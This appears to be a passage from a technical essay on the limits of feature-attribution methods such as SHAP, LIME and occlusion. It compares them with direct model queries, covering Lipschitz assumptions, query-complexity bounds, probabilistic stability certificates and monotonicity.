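Bilodeau and colleagues remark that SHAP and Integrated Gradients would fail even under the Lipschitz assumption, so that assumption alone does not explain why querying succeeds. Suppose the example is 0.5, the baseline is 0 and the range is 0.475 to 0.525, and consider two 1-Lipschitz models. One outputs 0.3 everywhere. The other does too, except between 0.505 and 0.525, where its output rises to 0.31 and falls back with slopes of 1 and −1.

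The two models agree at the example and at the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of zero in both. The sensitivity and specificity of any test based on this score therefore sum to at most one. A query at 0.517 distinguishes the models, because the first returns 0.3 and the second returns 0.308.

The query succeeds because it evaluates the model inside the range that the question is about.

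### What attribution methods themselves cost

Many attribution methods also query the model heavily, which weakens the obvious objection that direct queries take too much compute. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 × 500 samples for SHAP, about as many as the grid for ten features needs. Other methods need far fewer evaluations. Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and records how far the output drops, and RISE averages the outputs for many randomly masked copies. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) used 49 evaluations per image for Occlusion, 256 for RISE, and 16 forward and backward passes for Integrated Gradients.

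These perturbation methods do test the model on changed inputs, so they can show how covering a particular square changes the output. They guarantee nothing about changes they don't test. For instance, occlusion would give both watermark pixels a score of zero if it covered them separately.

LIME and KernelSHAP, the regression-based version of SHAP, save queries by fitting a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs, which assumes that the features' effects roughly add up. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculate the minimum number of queries any such method needs. They treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel, which can carry only limited information. If k of d features matter, identifying them takes log₂ of the number of possible sets, or roughly k log₂(d/k) bits. Dividing this by the most information one query can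 convey gives the minimum. With fewer queries, no method can reliably recover the set, however much computing power it has.

Ten relevant pixels out of 10,000 can be chosen in about 2¹¹¹ ways. If each query conveys at most half a bit, identifying the right set takes at least 222 queries. When every feature may matter and the method has to estimate every score, the minimum grows at least in proportion to d. Both minimums are far smaller than the exponential number of queries the Lipschitz test needs, because a linear model cannot have a small peak confined to one corner.

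Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate the limit with a photograph of an astronaut. Their "model" added up the brightness of the face region, plus noise. With 800 queries, they could not locate the face when they treated each of the roughly 10,000 pixels as a feature, but they could when they divided the image into about 60 larger patches. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the true one well when there were far fewer than 150 patches, but the match broke down as the number of patches approached 300.

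Such impossibility results depend on what the method may assume. The face region was a rectangle, and on a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, four numbers between 1 and 100 (at most 27 bits in total) describe any rectangle. A method that assumed a rectangular region could in principle need far fewer queries. The photograph example also doesn't cover networks whose features interact. Karakaya and Ercetin treat such interactions as additional noise, so even a perfectly recovered explanation would describe only the linear part of the model's response.

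### Asking how often the output changes

Checking whether the output ever changes takes exponentially many queries in the number of features, but estimating how often it changes takes a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of features. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to certify explanations that pick out the most important parts of an input. In one of its examples, LIME selects the patches of a photograph that lead a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef.

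They define the stability rate as the share of ways to reveal up to r more features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they reveal random sets of features and count. With

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²)

samples, the estimate is within t of the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. An error of 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 samples, whether the image has 196 patches or a million. If the prediction never changes in the sample, fewer are enough. After 299 unchanged predictions, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the possible additions would change it.

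Checking every possibility would take many more queries. In their experiments on images, the explanation consisted of a quarter of the 196 patches, and there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the remaining 147. Jin and colleagues describe the second calculation as certifying "hard" stability, which would mean that no addition changes the prediction, but the theorem shows only that few additions do. If just one of the 530,000 additions changed the prediction from turtle to reef, 299 samples would almost certainly miss it.

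The same is true of the peak in a corner of the ten-feature range. It occupies about a ten-millionth of the range, so sampling would correctly show that nearly all changes make no difference. That is a good answer for someone worried about ordinary variation between cases, but a poor one if someone, such as an applicant or an attacker, can search for the rare change that works.

Several related methods look for a small set of features that nearly determines the prediction. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) illustrates this with an input that has five yes-or-no features. When none of the features are fixed, a quarter of possible inputs get the same prediction as this one. Fixing the most influential feature raises the share to a half, fixing two raises it to seven eighths, and fixing three fully determines the prediction. The paper's algorithm estimates these shares by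 sampling but needs the model's weights to rank the features.

Without the weights, joint effects between features make it hard to find an explanation. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) tests a greedy method, which keeps adding whichever feature most reduces the prediction error, on a function built to mislead it. With no features, the error is 3/8. One distracting feature lowers it to 1/4. Adding part of a certain group of other features doesn't lower it further, so the greedy method stops after one feature. The error reaches zero only with the distracting feature and the complete group. The paper's own search finds such groups from queries alone, but it is practical only if the explanation is small.

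### When a few queries settle every case

A certificate is a set of features whose values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) studies how many queries it takes to find a small one. Even checking a proposed certificate can take many queries. If 20 yes-or-no features remain free, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and an arbitrary function's output might differ on just one of them. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) explains that verifying a certificate is probably intractable in general, even when the function's description is known.

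Earlier algorithms therefore relied on assumptions. Monotonicity is an especially powerful one. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant, and raising a feature can never turn an approval into a rejection. To check whether five of the applicant's features guarantee approval, one can set all the other features to their lowest values and query the model once. If the model still approves, it will do so for any values of those other features. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) concerns the harder problem of finding such a set of features, called a certificate, and presents certificates as a natural form of explanation for a classifier's prediction.

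Assuming monotonicity also removes the need for exponentially many queries to detect irrelevant features, though it did not help with visualisations. If the output never falls as any of the ten features rises, it is lowest when all ten are at the bottom of their ranges and highest when all are at the top, so two queries replace the grid of 59,049.

### An unknown limit on steepness

The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 is only as reliable as the user's value for L. If the model in the worked example can be five times as steep as the user believes, the target shrinks from 0.02 to 0.004, and five queries find an interior peak only 34 per cent of the time. When ten features vary together, doubling L multiplies the number of queries needed by about a thousand.

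Jin and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant of a network is often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. One remedy is to replace the model with a smoothed version, which averages the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the input and has a known Lipschitz constant. But the guarantee then applies to the smoothed model, and heavy smoothing makes that model less accurate. In the method Jin and colleagues examine, keeping each feature with a probability of a quarter certifies an explanation against at most two added features. Each output of the smoothed model also requires many queries to the original, 64 in their accuracy tests.

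An error in L can only invalidate the verdict that a feature is irrelevant. If a query returns a different output, that proves the model uses the feature, whatever L is. But an auditor who finds no effect from a watermark still has to defend the value of L.

### Changed inputs that would never occur

Many of the inputs in these tests could not come from a real case. For example, raising an applicant's monthly income while leaving their annual income unchanged describes a person who could not exist. The output is still a fact about the model, but the applicant may never encounter it, and it may be of little use for predicting how the network responds to real inputs. Geirhos and colleagues exploited this kind of difference between synthetic and real inputs when they added a circuit that recognised synthetic images. A developer could presumably build one that recognises half-covered photographs.

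SHAP has the same difficulty. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* explains that its marginal form breaks the dependence between known and missing features, which allows impossible combinations. Its conditional form avoids these but requires knowledge of how the features depend on one another. Someone who queries the model directly faces the same choice, but can choose to suit the question. The applicant can raise both income figures together, and a radiologist can have the watermark edited out of an X-ray instead of painting a black square over it. Small changes, such as those in Theorem 5.1, are also less likely to produce impossible inputs than the large changes involved in masking.

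### Do many queries amount to an explanation?

Most people would not call a list of 59,049 outputs an explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that closely approximates the original in a certain region. The list is too complex to meet this definition, but the conclusion drawn from it can. If the grid shows that the output never changes by as much as 1 per cent, a constant approximates the model to within 1 per cent throughout the range, and no model is simpler than a constant. If the output does change by that much, the user has a specific input that proves it, much like a counterfactual explanation.

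The result covers only one example and one range, so the next patient's X-ray requires a new set of queries. It also covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. A radiologist who hasn't noticed the watermark won't vary it, and might first learn of it from a heat map, which comes with no guarantee.
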